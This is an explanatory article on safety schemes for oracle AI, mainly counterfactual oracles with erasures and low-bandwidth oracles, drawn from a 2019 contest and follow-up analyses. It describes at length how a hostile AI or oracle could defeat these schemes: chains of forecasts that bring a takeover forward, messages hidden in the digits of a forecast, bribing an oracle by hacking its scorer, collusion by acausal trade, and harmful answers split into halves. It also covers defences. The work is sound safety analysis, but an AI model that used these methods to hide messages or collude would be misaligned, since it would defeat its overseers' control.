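Dai pointed out that his first entry was close to an earlier idea of Paul Christiano's. Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight", when Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Christiano's Arbital essay on the subject, *Human in counterfactual loop*, starts with the usual arrangements for a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. The machine may act without supervision, do only what a person tells it to do, or act by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

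Christiano proposes another method, in which the machine flips a biased coin whenever it needs a decision from its supervisor. The coin comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. On heads, the machine gives a person the relevant information and asks for a decision, which may arrive long afterwards. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on the prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult the person about ten times a day. One supervisor could therefore oversee thousands of machines and spend an hour on a decision that a machine has to make in a second. A group could take the person's place, and Christiano mentions a whole democracy as one possibility.

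He gives two reasons for not lowering the probability to zero. First, the machine needs some real decisions to learn from, although it can learn much from other sources. For example, if a person has said "Please be careful with those boxes", a capable machine can infer that the person would object to a plan that drops them. Second, the person must stay in practice, because somebody who steps in very rarely may forget what the job is.

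The second reason applies to the forum too. If members read predicted posts for several years and stop writing their own, they will have little to say in the month after an erasure. The oracle predicts what they would write in that month, so its posts will get worse as the members lose their skills. Users can prevent this by paying some people to keep writing, which uses up part of the saving.

Christiano claims that the human ceiling also limits how capable the predictor must be. Because the machine only predicts a person, it never needs more than human ability to do this well, so good enough predictors will exist by the time AI is broadly as capable as people. With a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that the human supervisor would also have made.

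A weak predictor will make errors that a person would have caught, but Christiano thinks it could still do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. He proposes a test in which researchers record the circumstances of a decision and have people deliberate about it at length. They then compare how well the AI and a person answering on the spot predict the result of the deliberation. If the AI predicts better, the objection to letting it decide becomes much weaker.

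None of this stops a machine that tries to bypass its supervisor. Christiano says that every kind of supervision requires the machine's cooperation, and that the predictor adds one more part that can fail to the many that already exist.

Dai later treated Christiano's scheme as a counterfactual oracle that imitates people, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. During the contest he had also asked how this compares with other ways of imitating people, such as generative adversarial training, where a second model learns to tell human work from imitations and the first model is rewarded for fooling it. A vague survey would do badly there, since the second model would soon learn that the forum's best posts are not like that. But the second model is again complicated software that reads the oracle's text, so it is open to attack through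 that text. Armstrong replied that he wasn't sure how these ideas were related.

### Posts that another AI wrote

A participant called wizzwizz4 thought Dai's first entry would be incredibly dangerous if the oracle had any ulterior motive, especially a wish to help future oracles make the world match their answers. The design assumes it has none. If that is wrong, ten long posts would give the oracle far more room for hidden messages, and far more chances to influence people who work on AI safety, than the proofs in Giammona's entry.

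Chris Leong pointed out that even if the oracle is perfectly honest, another AI might have written some of the predicted posts to manipulate people, and the oracle would deliver those posts a month early. Dai replied that if this seemed a realistic danger during the period in question, the users could replace the public forum with a private one inside an AI safety research team.

A private forum keeps out strangers, but team members still read text from outside and may use AI systems to draft their own. Shorter periods also help, because less can change in a month than in ten years.

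The danger also grows with the quality users ask for. Suppose a hostile AI would write one post in a hundred. If users want a good post, and 20% of human posts and 50% of the AI's are that good, the chance that a good post comes from the AI is about 2.5%. If they want an extraordinary post, and only 0.1% of human posts but still 50% of the AI's qualify, the chance is about 83%. Drawing a hundred texts and keeping the best has the same problem. Users who ask for no more than a competent person could write are much safer.

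This argument became more pressing as language models improved. In July 2020 a post on the forum asked what specific dangers would arise if people had GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language model GPT-3, write an Alignment Forum post. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing texts, and grade its predictions with the logarithmic score. To get a prediction of a future post, a user can write a heading with a title, a date next year and a high vote count, and let the model continue. Steering a model with such headings is called conditioning a predictive model. In 2023, researchers studying this method identified a central risk, which is that the model may predict what a dangerous AI would write.

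The heading does not make the model a counterfactual oracle, because no erasures occur and so nobody scores it on the posts that people go on to write. Its archive contains no genuine page dated next year, so it may treat the heading as a mistake or as fiction and produce a typical post from the recent past. Most language models in use today have also been trained further on ratings of their answers, so they no longer simply predict what a person would write.

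Users can test how well a model predicts new findings by describing experiments from papers published after its training data ends and comparing its predictions with the published results. They would have to account for which results tend to get published. If 80% of papers report that the new method beat the old one, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting success, without using any information about the experiments.

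AI systems can now also do some research themselves by writing code, running experiments and drafting the report. Their reports can include real measurements, which a predicted post cannot, and their results can go beyond what people would have found. But these systems lack the protection that Dai's entry was meant to provide. If developers reward a system for reports that impress readers, it can be rewarded for an impressive report that is wrong.

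## A message from one's own future, and forecasts that chain together

In *Contest*, a participant called cousin_it proposed a question that leaves the kind of text unspecified, unlike a request for next month's forum posts. The users promise that, after an erasure, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves, drawing on what happened that week. The oracle forecasts this message. If there is no erasure, the users read the forecast on the day they ask for it.

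The message could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. Nobody has to think of the right question beforehand. Someone who asks only about share prices won't be warned of a flood, but a person writing a week later knows the flood mattered more. Keeping the commitment takes about an hour of writing.

The oracle still has to predict what the writer will know. It may be able to forecast a flood from rainfall and river levels, but its forecast of the winning numbers in a lottery with 14 million combinations would be little better than a guess.

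Wei Dai thought cousin_it's entry was about as general as his own scheme, in which the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend and a machine carries it out. The committee could recommend showing the operator a message, and cousin_it's message could recommend an action. The main difference is that in cousin_it's scheme, a person reads the message and decides what to do.

### How the messages form a chain

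cousin_it noticed that people could relay messages from much further ahead than a week, and thought this would be dangerous. Suppose users ask a seven-day oracle for a message every day, with a separate 1% draw each time. On day 0, the oracle forecasts what the writer would write on day 7 if nobody had read the day 0 answer. By day 7, however, the writer has read the answers from other days. The day 7 answer forecasts a message from day 14, and the writer will pass on anything important in it. The day 14 message can include news from day 21 in the same way, and 52 such steps reach day 364. People can therefore read news from a year ahead, although no oracle forecasts more than a week.

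Erasing an answer along the way makes little difference. If the day 7 answer is hidden, the writer still has the day 6 answer, which reaches day 13.

The danger is that a hostile AI may control the messages from the future. Suppose that, without any messages, somebody would release such an AI on day 360, and by day 361 it would control what the writer sends.

1. On day 354, the oracle forecasts the message of day 361. The hostile AI would write that message, so an accurate forecast is the AI's text.
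2. People read the text on day 354. It looks like useful advice, but following it leads them to start the hostile AI on day 355.
3. On day 348, the oracle forecasts the message of day 355. By then people will almost certainly have read the day 354 answer and started the AI, so the AI writes this message too.
4. People read that text on day 348 and start the AI on day 349.

Each round like the one in steps 3 and 4 brings the takeover forward by six days, so after 59 rounds the AI starts on day 1. Every oracle in the chain has forecast accurately, and none needed a goal beyond its score.

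Armstrong's $150 award to cousin_it in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* was for finding this flaw.

### What the chain needs

Forecasts can chain together only if their periods overlap. If users asked a seven-day oracle only once a week, always after the previous message was due, no writer would have already read a message from a later date.

The answers also have to be long enough to carry a harmful message. Free text is, and a long list of numbers may be too. An AI that controlled a market could choose prices whose last digits encode a message, and an accurate forecast would reproduce those digits. A thousand prices with three spare digits each can carry about 10,000 bits, or roughly 1,250 characters.

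Dai pointed out a less obvious condition. The hostile AI must be willing to act for the sake of a world it does not live in. The oracle forecasts what happens after an erasure, when nobody reads the forecast. An AI that writes a manipulative message in that world gains nothing, and the benefit goes to a hostile AI in the world where people did read the forecast.

Philosophers call this choice counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Once you have seen tails, you can only lose by paying, yet people disposed to pay do better on average. The hostile AI is in the position of someone who has seen tails. It may only have to write a message, and with an erasure probability of 1%, the world that benefits is 99 times as likely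 as its own. But an AI that cares only about what its actions cause from now on would have no reason to write it.

Finally, somebody must already be about to build a hostile AI. Armstrong observed in a follow-up analysis that the chain can make such an AI arrive sooner but can't create one unless the oracles cooperate. The relevant risk is the one in the world without the oracle's answer. cousin_it thought the problem would be especially bad if people relied on oracles for AI safety work, because an erasure would take that help away. If the chance of a hostile AI within the forecast period is 1% with the oracle's help and 3% without it, the messages come from the world where it is 3%.

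### An AI that rewards the oracle

Armstrong's analysis also describes a case in which a hostile AI rewards the oracle more directly. An oracle forecasts a number two days ahead, and a hostile AI takes over after one day. The AI can then set the number to match the forecast, or break into the scorer and give the oracle the maximum reward. It does so only if the forecast contained a message that would have led people to start the AI sooner. The oracle therefore has a reason to hide such a message in the less significant digits of its forecast.

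The safety argument relied on a hidden answer having no effect on the outcome, because nobody reads it. That fails if a hostile AI finds the answer in storage and acts on it. This requires the hostile AI to act for another world, but the oracle only has to pursue its own reward.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if its answers take no account of their effects on the world. It equates this with considering only what an answer causes directly and ignoring any influence through other agents. Such an oracle would not respond to the hostile AI's offer. It would still forecast the hostile AI's text if that is what the writer would send, so consequence-blindness does not break the chain of messages.

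### Ways to break the chain

cousin_it first concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles with long answers at all, and posted this as a separate, tentative entry. Dai thought this was too categorical, because using such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, depending on the probabilities. A team that expects others to build a hostile AI within two years, for example, may reduce the danger more by getting a month's research early than it adds by reading the forecasts. Dai also saw that the concern was wider than the contest. It applies to Christiano's scheme for a person whom a machine rarely consults, and perhaps to other methods that depend on predicting people.

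As a precaution, cousin_it considered keeping forecast periods short and never using an oracle within the period of another. Users of a seven-day oracle would get one answer a week instead of seven. Everyone in the world would have to cooperate, and following the rule protects only people in the past. People reading a message today are safe only if oracle users keep to the rule next week and afterwards, when they may be tempted by longer or overlapping periods.

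Another participant suggested insurance that pays out after an erasure. Because erasures are rare, premiums would be low and the payout could be large enough for users to do something about the danger. cousin_it replied that compensating clients would not stop a hostile AI from arising by itself after an erasure. The discussion then led cousin_it to a better rule, under which people stop using oracles for N days whenever an N-day oracle has an erasure, and the insurance helps pay for the pause. Otherwise, they can use oracles as often as they like.

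On day 354, the oracle still forecasts a message from the hostile AI, which would otherwise arise by itself on day 360. People read the forecast and start the AI on day 355. But the day 348 oracle forecasts the day 355 message in a world where an erasure hid its own answer, so nobody used an oracle between those days. In that world nobody read the day 354 forecast, so nobody started the AI early, and a person writes the message. The day 348 answer is therefore harmless, as are the earlier ones. The hostile AI gains five days instead of nearly a year, and with a seven-day oracle it can never gain more than seven.

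If the oracle's answers are worth $1 million a day, a seven-day pause costs $7 million. If an erasure happens once in a hundred questions, a fair premium is $70,000 a question, or 7% of the value of an answer.

The pause is another commitment that has to be believable, and it has to cover every oracle whose answers could reach the writer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that users would break it, and that they draw the message at random from the oracle's probabilities. The day 348 answer then has about a 10% chance of being the hostile AI's text. One round earlier the chance is only about 1%, because someone would have to break two pauses, so even an imperfect promise weakens the chain quickly.

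Armstrong proposed several other remedies in his follow-up analysis, though he thought none of them was a clean solution:

- **A gap in the calendar.** If no forecast period covers a certain date, no message can cross it. With seven-day oracles, everyone would have to stop asking for the week before that date. Earlier oracles are then safe unless a hostile AI arises before the gap.
- **Guarding the oracle.** People shut the oracle down with no reward if a takeover seems near, so the AI must defeat the guards before it can pay the oracle.
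- **Early rewards.** An oracle that makes many forecasts over a year receives a stream of rewards, but values later ones much less. A shutdown cancels them all.

If the oracle values a reward half as much for each month of delay, rewards after the sixth month are worth about 1.5% of the year's total. A hostile AI that takes over in month six can offer no more than that, so a 2% risk of losing everything would make the offer unattractive. Guards and early rewards protect against an AI that rewards the oracle, but not against an accurate forecast of a text that the AI would write.

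### Several oracles at once

Users usually promise not to take an erased question to a second oracle, which already prevents a simpler case of the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke write E₁ and E₂ for the erasures that hide the two oracles' answers. The users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer, but oracle 1 does best by giving E(F | E₁).

The company with an undisturbed profit of 6 shows the size of the error. Oracle 2 forecasts 6, and if people read this, the profit becomes 7.8. If ε is 1%, oracle 1 therefore forecasts

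E(F | E₁) = 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78

when the users wanted 6. The rule against asking a second oracle removes this error, but it doesn't prevent cousin_it's chain. There the users never repeat a question, since each day they ask about a different day's message. The N-day pause extends the rule to cover all questions.

Nobody has to break a promise for the same error to occur. One participant pointed out that several groups might build their own oracles to forecast the same market. Suppose two firms each do this for the company above, with separate draws. When an erasure hides firm A's forecast, investors still read firm B's 99% of the time, so A's oracle learns from profits that B's forecast has raised. The same happens to B's oracle. If both settle at the same forecast o, it satisfies

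o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6

which gives o ≈ 10.4. An ordinary oracle scored on its published forecasts would settle at 10.5, so the erasures have achieved almost nothing. If the firms share one random draw, investors never see either forecast when the oracles are scored, and both oracles settle at 6.

Armstrong's most general remedy is to ask each oracle what would happen if an erasure hid its own answer and every other oracle's answer during its forecast period. This also prevents the chain, but somebody has to specify all of those oracles, including ones that other people have not yet built. The oracles also need to share a single random draw that decides whether their answers are erased, because with seven separate draws at 1%, all seven answers would be erased together only once in 100 trillion cases.

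Separate draws could even allow oracles to bring about a hostile AI that nobody was going to build. Suppose that each oracle's expected score after an erasure is 0.5. Hiding a harmful message lowers an oracle's own score by 0.1, but if people read the message, it leads to an AI that raises the other oracle's score by 0.3. An oracle that considers only its own choice does better without a message, scoring 0.5 instead of 0.4. If both hide messages, however, each expects about 0.7. Two similar oracles might reach this result without communicating if each reasons that the other will choose as it does, which is called acausal trade. A shared draw removes the gain, because people never read one oracle's message when the other is scored.

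A commenter imagined a similar loop between an oracle that forecasts share prices and one that forecasts crop yields. Each forecast contains the code of a hostile AI, which would arrange prices and harvests to match the forecasts. Both forecasts would then be accurate, although the AI would not have arisen without them. The loop only requires each oracle to assume that people will read the other's answer, so the two don't need to cooperate.

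Some entries use a second oracle deliberately. The entrant sandfort proposed having one oracle forecast the score of another's long answer, with a shared draw, and discarding the answer if the forecast score is too far below the maximum. If a share will be worth either $80 or $140 and the first oracle forecasts $110, the second would predict an error of $30 either way, and users could reject the forecast. The oracles share a draw because the first answer has a score only after an erasure. With separate 1% draws, the second oracle would get a usable score once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 100.

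### Limiting what a hostile message can do

Even without a chain of forecasts, a hostile AI could arise within the period of a single forecast and write the message. If there is a 10% chance of this, and users draw one message from the oracle's probabilities, they have a 10% chance of reading the AI's text.

One entrant wanted to extract information from the messages without reading any of them. The method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for answering questions about a database of, say, medical records without revealing much about any one patient. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers, so that changing one record only slightly changes the probability of each answer.

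Suppose a program draws 100 messages, ten of them written by hostile AIs. If replacing one message can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 1.01, replacing all ten can multiply it by at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105. The entrant counts doubling a probability as one bit of influence, so the AIs have at most about 0.14 bits, even if they cooperate and know exactly how the program works.

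The entrant's example was to count how many messages sound panicked, and to make each reported count 1% less likely for every step away from the true one. A report that is wrong by 50 is then 61% as likely as the correct one, so a count out of 100 is nearly worthless. If the AIs are allowed a full bit of influence, a report that is wrong by 10 is half as likely as the correct one, and one that is wrong by 20 is a quarter as likely. Users could then distinguish widespread panic from calm, but not much else. Drawing more messages doesn't improve the precision, because a tenth of the new ones would be hostile too.

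Dai objected that the restriction seemed to rule out many desirable uses, including all of his own entries, and that counting panicked messages did not seem very useful. The entrant agreed that the noise would completely scramble a list of messages that a person wanted to read. The entrant suggested another use, finding a trading strategy that makes money even if some of the forecast prices are fake. But traders who assume fewer fakes can trade more aggressively, so competition favors those who take the danger least seriously.

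A comment on Armstrong's analysis applied the idea to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a line of research will pay off within a month. Suppose the chance of a hostile AI in that month is 1%. Users ask whether the oracle's probability of "yes" is above 20%, instead of drawing an answer. The AI can shift that probability by at most one percentage point. If it is above 20%, the probability of "yes" without a hostile AI is at least 19.2%, and otherwise it is at most 20.2%. The AI can change the reply only when the probability without a hostile AI is close to 20%.

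### A message that arrives when needed

A message that people read at once changes what they do for the whole forecast period, so its later parts may soon be out of date. sandfort's other counterfactual entry lets the oracle choose the delivery time. The users fix an episode of length T and a list of possible messages, and the oracle picks a message and a time t. If there is no erasure, a program delivers the message at t. If there is an erasure, nothing arrives, and at the end of the episode the users enter the message they would have preferred and the time t* when they would have wanted it. The oracle's reward is then −(t* − t)² if its message matches theirs, and minus infinity otherwise. The infinite penalty would cause trouble with a long list of messages, but sandfort's examples need only one, an alert.

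The users must not find out about an erasure until the episode ends. They then behave the same way up to time t whether or not an erasure happened, so the forecast is still accurate when the alert arrives. In one example, researchers receive an alert to stop a project just before it starts to produce dangerous or worthless results, and they keep the useful results from before then. In another, investors trading on a list of predicted prices learn when their own trades have made the rest of the list unreliable.

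Squared error is a poor choice for a safety alert. If the danger is equally likely to begin on day 40 or day 80, the best forecast under squared error is day 60, which is twenty days too late half the time. If the penalty for each day of lateness is instead nine times the penalty for each day of earliness, the oracle picks the latest day with at most a 10% chance of being too late, which here is day 40.

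The scheme also depends on people recognising the danger by the end of the episode and still having access to the oracle. A hostile AI that had taken over could enter a late time itself. sandfort suggested letting users update their entry during the episode and starting with a default that sends an alert at the beginning. The default helps if people lose contact with the oracle before they can enter anything, but not if the AI can change it.

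### How far ahead to ask

Longer forecast periods increase the drawbacks of both the pauses and the remaining single step. The table assumes that users ask one question a day when no pause is in force, that ε is 1%, and that a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising in any month.

| Forecast period | Share of days lost to pauses | Chance that a hostile AI arises in time to write the message |
|---|---|---|
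| One day | 1% | 0.03% |
| One week | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| One month | 23% | 1% |
| One year | 78% | 11% |

Repeating a question recovers part of what is lost by using a shorter period. The users who read predicted forum posts about once a week and waited the full 30 days after an erasure were already following the pause, as long as they used no other oracle in the meantime.

A long forecast period is easier to justify if the answer is short. An alert that can arrive on any day of the year lets a hostile AI choose among 365 days, which is about 8.5 bits of information, whereas ten forum posts could hold a detailed plan. Armstrong similarly concluded that people could allow oracles longer answers if their forecast periods were shorter. With a period of a few minutes, a hostile AI would have to take over the world and reward the oracle within that time. Apart from proofs and other answers that a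 program can check, few questions worth asking can be settled that quickly.

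## Picking from a short list, and checking an answer part by part

An oracle that can only pick from a short list has little room to send a harmful message. Half of the main prize money in the 2019 contest was for questions for this kind of oracle, called a low-bandwidth oracle. People read each answer, act on it and then score it, so the oracle learns from every question instead of one in a hundred. Users protect themselves by leaving off the list any answer that might lead them to give the oracle more control.

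### How a list and a reward make a question

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the list supplies one part of the question and the reward supplies the other. Suppose the list L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle names one of them, o. At the end of the week the users rank the companies by how much their shares gained, and the oracle receives

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

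where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the one it named. With 1,000 companies, naming the best earns 999/999, or 1. The second best earns 998/999, the 500th earns about 0.5 and the last earns 0. The answer carries about 10 bits.

The users don't have to put the question into words. They can send the oracle the formula, but a capable oracle could infer their goal without it, even if they can't describe that goal. Armstrong's sample question about which friend will surprise him most was partly meant to show him what he means by "surprise".

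A reward can also measure something slightly different from what the users want to know. Suppose one company is certain to finish 100th with a gain of 5%, and another is equally likely to finish first, having doubled, or last, having lost 20%. The formula gives them expected rewards of 0.90 and 0.50, so the oracle names the steady company. An investor who cares about average profit would prefer the risky one, which gains 40% on average. To get that answer, the users would have to make the reward equal to the percentage gain.

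In one entry in *Contest*, the reward sets a threshold. The oracle says yes or no to whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area by a certain date. "No" earns 0. "Yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't. If the oracle puts the chance at q, the expected reward for "yes" is

q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1

which is positive exactly when q is greater than p. With p at 10%, a correct alarm earns 9 and a false one costs 1, so a "yes" tells people that the oracle puts the chance above 10%.

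### Answers that make themselves true

A share price, unlike an earthquake, depends on what people have read. Suppose companies A, B and C would gain 10%, 8% and 7% in a week if the oracle named none of them, and that being named adds 5 points. Under the rank formula, the oracle earns the full reward for naming any of them, since even C would then gain 12%, beating A's 10%. If the reward is instead the named company's percentage gain, A is still the best answer, with a reward of 15.

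Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best when the oracle stays silent is also the best one for it to give. Adding a tiny company D, which would gain 1% by itself but another 20 points if the oracle named it, can break this property. An oracle rewarded by percentage gain would name D and earn 21. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the answer makes an unlikely outcome likely. In Armstrong's example with about a thousand companies, the programmers invest discreetly to keep the answer's effect small.

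cousin_it described a version of the problem that involves a hostile AI. In Wei Dai's entry "Consequentialist", the oracle picks the action with the best consequences from a list that people wrote, and judges later score what happened. Suppose a hostile AI is about to take over and one of the listed actions would stop it. The AI could give the oracle the maximum reward once it was in control, so the oracle recommends something else. A short list does not prevent this, since one bad choice is enough.

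### Comparing the oracle's pick with a random one

For many questions, nobody will ever have a full ranking of the possible answers. Users who ask which of 1,000 research projects to fund can't afford to run them all, and if they fund only the oracle's choice, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project, drawn at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This judgement can be entirely subjective. In the counterfactual version, the users fund only random projects, and only after an erasure.

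Comparing the oracle's choice with the random project replaces the full ranking. If the oracle's choice has rank r, then |L| − r of the other |L| − 1 projects are worse, so its chance of beating a random one of them is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), which is the same as the rank formula. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss therefore has the same average as the reward from ranking all 1,000 projects, but the users have to run only two.

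Basing the reward on the margin instead cancels out anything that affects both projects, such as generous judges. It also favours the project with the highest expected quality, whereas rewarding a win favours the one with the best expected rank.

Either way, half the money goes to a project that nobody recommended, and the verdict may be unreliable. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three experts compared each of 60 proposals written by a language model with one derived from a published paper. By majority vote, the model's proposal won 25 times, lost 25 times and tied 10 times. All three experts agreed on only 5–12% of the judgements, and they would have agreed on 11% if they had chosen at random among "better", "worse" and "equal". Finished projects should be easier to compare than proposals. But if judges identify the better project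 only 60% of the time, the best project on the list wins 60% of its comparisons and a middling one wins 50%. Telling those rates apart with any confidence would take about 100 comparisons.

### The two joint winners

The main low-bandwidth prize went jointly to two entries. In one, William Saunders (posting as William_S) proposed using the oracle to criticise a plan for building safe AI. People list lines of thought that might expose problems with the plan, such as open questions and ways it could fail. The oracle picks one, and the users draw another at random. They think about both for a fixed time and judge which was more useful, giving a very high mark to a line that exposes a fatal problem they had missed. The oracle gets its reward if its choice wins.

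Suppose the list has 64 lines, so the answer carries 6 bits, and each line takes a week to think through. If only one line exposes a fatal flaw, people working in random order would need more than 32 weeks on average to reach it. With a perfect oracle they would need two weeks, one for the line it picks and one for the random line.

The oracle can't raise a criticism that nobody put on the list. After the contest closed, John Maxwell suggested letting it highlight lines of the plan. It could also pick up to three paragraphs, from a huge collection of papers and forum posts, that together come closest to identifying the flaw. Choosing three paragraphs out of a million gives an answer of about 57 bits. That gives the oracle much more influence over its readers than a short list would, although they would still read only text that people had written.

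The other joint winner was Dai's "Pre-Crime 2", which asks where to look for evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. Each answer combines a location on Earth with a kind of place, such as "basement" or "browser history". The police search there, and if they find enough evidence, they search whoever it implicates more intrusively. The reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Dai thought this could provide a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent catastrophes that threaten humanity.

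The list is short only compared with free text. The Earth's land covers about 149 million square kilometres, or 1.5 trillion squares of 10 metres by 10. Choosing one square takes about 40 bits, and choosing among 100 kinds of place takes nearly 7 more. The total is 47 bits, as much as ten random letters. Choosing one of a million addresses in a single city and one of 16 kinds of place would take 24 bits.

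Rewarding seriousness also makes the searches more intrusive than the entry suggests. Suppose a terrorist plot is worth 1,000 points and a burglary 5. An address with a 1% chance of a plot has an expected reward of 10, and one with a 90% chance of stolen goods has 4.5. The oracle names the first address, and 99 times out of 100 the police search innocent people. If an empty search costs the oracle 10 points, the expected rewards become 0.1 and 3.5, and the oracle names the second. The size of the penalty determines how many innocent people the police search for each plot they uncover.

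Dai's "Bug Finder" applies the same pattern to software. The oracle names a place in a program and a type of bug, experts look for that bug there, and the reward depends on how serious it is. For a million lines of code and four types of bug, the answer carries about 22 bits. Existing software can estimate which lines are most likely to contain bugs. If it narrowed the search to 1,000 lines, 12 bits would be enough.

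### Judges who can be swayed

People who know which option the oracle chose may treat it differently. Officers searching an address that a trusted oracle named may find ordinary objects suspicious. Another entrant dealt with this problem in a scheme for choosing experiments:

1. The oracle ranks a million proposed experiments by how much practical knowledge each would yield.
2. A program draws three of them at random and tells people which three, but not how the oracle ranked them.
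3. The program keeps the oracle's order for those three and the names of its top ten, shuffled, and deletes everything else.
4. People run the three experiments, and independent experts rank the results.
5. The program reveals what it kept. The oracle gets a positive score only if its order matches the experts'.

Three experiments can be ranked in six orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of matching. An oracle that only guesses has a 1 in 216 chance of matching three times in a row.

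The ten names carry about 177 bits, far more than the answers in the winning entries. But people see the names only after the experts have given their verdict, so a program could reward the oracle and shut it down before anyone reads them. The weakness is that the random draw hardly ever tests the names, because its three experiments include one of the top ten only about 3 times in 100,000.

Hiding the oracle's choice does not help if judges are impressed by the wrong things. One entry resembles Saunders's, but has the oracle pick a paragraph from a technical plan. A team then works on that paragraph for perhaps three months and rates its own progress. Participants in the discussion under the entry acknowledged that this rewards apparent insight, and one replied that the problem will remain until somebody can measure actual insight. Judges can rate a line of thought that leads to an exciting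 but mistaken argument above one that finds a real but dull error. The random comparison can't correct this, because the same people judge both.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge who reads only the final text can't tell whether anyone checked its claims against the literature, and so may reward hiding the earlier work an idea depends on. In a test on 26 pairs, a language model compared the next version of an idea by its own authors with a rewrite that another model produced in one attempt without tools. The judge preferred the authors' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 9, and had no consistent preference in 4. The paper proposes letting the judge search the literature and having people check some of its verdicts.

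Narrower questions also help. For *Idea2Plan* (2025), two people answered yes-or-no questions about 30 research plans and agreed 88.4% of the time. The best AI judge scored 0.937 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed "yes" answers. Every AI judge made more errors in the plan's favour than against it, which is a problem when the judge's job is to find a fatal flaw.

Using a market to judge answers has its own dangers. James Miller proposed that the oracle choose up to seven elements or compounds and their percentages. The users would then try to make a new material from them and auction the rights, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. Donald Hobson objected that this would reward the oracle for inventing something obviously very dangerous, because several governments would bid to keep it from one another.

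### A ten-bit answer in two halves

Users who want a longer answer than they consider safe may be tempted to split it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that people trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough to pick from a list of 32, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. These people could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the last 5.

This is dangerous if the users can check only the whole answer. Suppose each oracle gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, but one of the 1,024 combinations is a message that leads people to release the oracles, after which each gets 10. Each oracle then does best by supplying its half of that message, as long as it expects the other to do the same. Neither half is harmful alone, and every item on both lists passed inspection. The oracles don't need to communicate if both can work out the same message. A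 single oracle whose reward depends on a series of questions can also deliver such a message by spreading it across answers that are each harmless alone.

If people can verify the first half by itself, they can run the first oracle, check its answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. Its reward is then settled before there is anything to combine its answer with, so it does best by giving the correct half. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem in this case, but a small risk seems to remain, because the second oracle could still complete the harmful message if that message begins with the correct first half. For a single harmful message chosen at random, the chance of this is 1 in 32. A program that checks and rewards the second oracle before anyone reads the joined answer would remove this risk too.

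They conclude from this that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles have answers that break into small parts, so people can verify each part before asking for the next.

| Question | First part | Can people check it before going on? |
|---|---|---|
| What are the prime factors of this number? | One factor | Yes, by dividing |
| Which of 1,024 changes broke this program? | Whether the fault is in the first 512 | Yes, by running the version after change 512 |
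| How can chemists make this compound? | The first reaction | Partly, since they can analyse the product but may not know whether it leads to the compound |
| How can someone prove this theorem? | A smaller result to prove first | Partly, since a checker can confirm the result but not that it will help |
| What is this forgotten password? | The first half | No, because the lock tests only the whole |
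| Which research programme will succeed? | The first project | Only after the project is finished |

The questions that fit the rule best are often ones that people could answer without an oracle. A person can open a combination lock with 1,024 settings in about 33 tries on average if it clicks when the first half is right (16.5 tries for each half), but needs about 512 if it tests only the whole combination. In *Contest*, a reader raised the same point about the forgotten Bitcoin passwords, asking why people couldn't check every password on the list. An oracle is worth having when each check is expensive. If a try costs $1,000, an oracle cuts the average cost of opening the clicking lock from $33,000 to $2,000, or one try for each half.

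Part of an answer can also be right but look wrong on its own. Suppose the users score each piece of advice on designing a processor by how much faster it makes the processor. The best design may need two changes, the first of which slows the processor by 2% until the second makes it 20% faster. Rewarding each step would favour a smaller, immediate improvement.

One participant tentatively suggested asking a batch of valuable questions and rewarding the oracle only for answers that people could judge afterwards. If the oracle can tell which answers people won't be able to judge, it has no reason to answer those questions well. With twenty unjudged yes-or-no answers, it could choose 20 bits of its output freely.

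Gurkenglas proposed limiting the oracle's influence without shortening the list. The oracle writes a program that gives an answer at random, and proves to a simple checker that no answer is more than c times as likely as under a default, such as equal chances for all. If 1,024 answers have equal chances by default and c is 32, no answer, including the right one, can have more than a 1 in 32 chance in each run. This limits the oracle to about 5 bits of influence over a 10-bit answer, but users will probably need many runs to get the right answer, and every further run adds to the oracle's influence.

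### Joining many short answers

In sandfort's contest entry, each oracle in a chain adds a short piece of advice on building a processor. The chain is affordable because the users test an answer, drawn at random, only after an erasure. With twenty ordinary low-bandwidth oracles, the users would have to build a processor to test each oracle's advice. With sandfort's scheme and an erasure probability of 1%, they expect to build fewer than one test processor in five attempts at the full chain.

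It also weakens the motive for collusion, since an oracle gains nothing from the joined message's effects if people read its piece. sandfort expected the joined advice to be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. Twenty pieces, each picked from a list of a thousand, hold about 200 bits in total.

However, the last piece has the same weakness as the second half of the ten-bit answer. An oracle that knows the earlier advice may find a piece that turns that advice into something harmful, and the oracle would earn a high score if the draw selected that piece.

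### AI critics and bug finders since the contest

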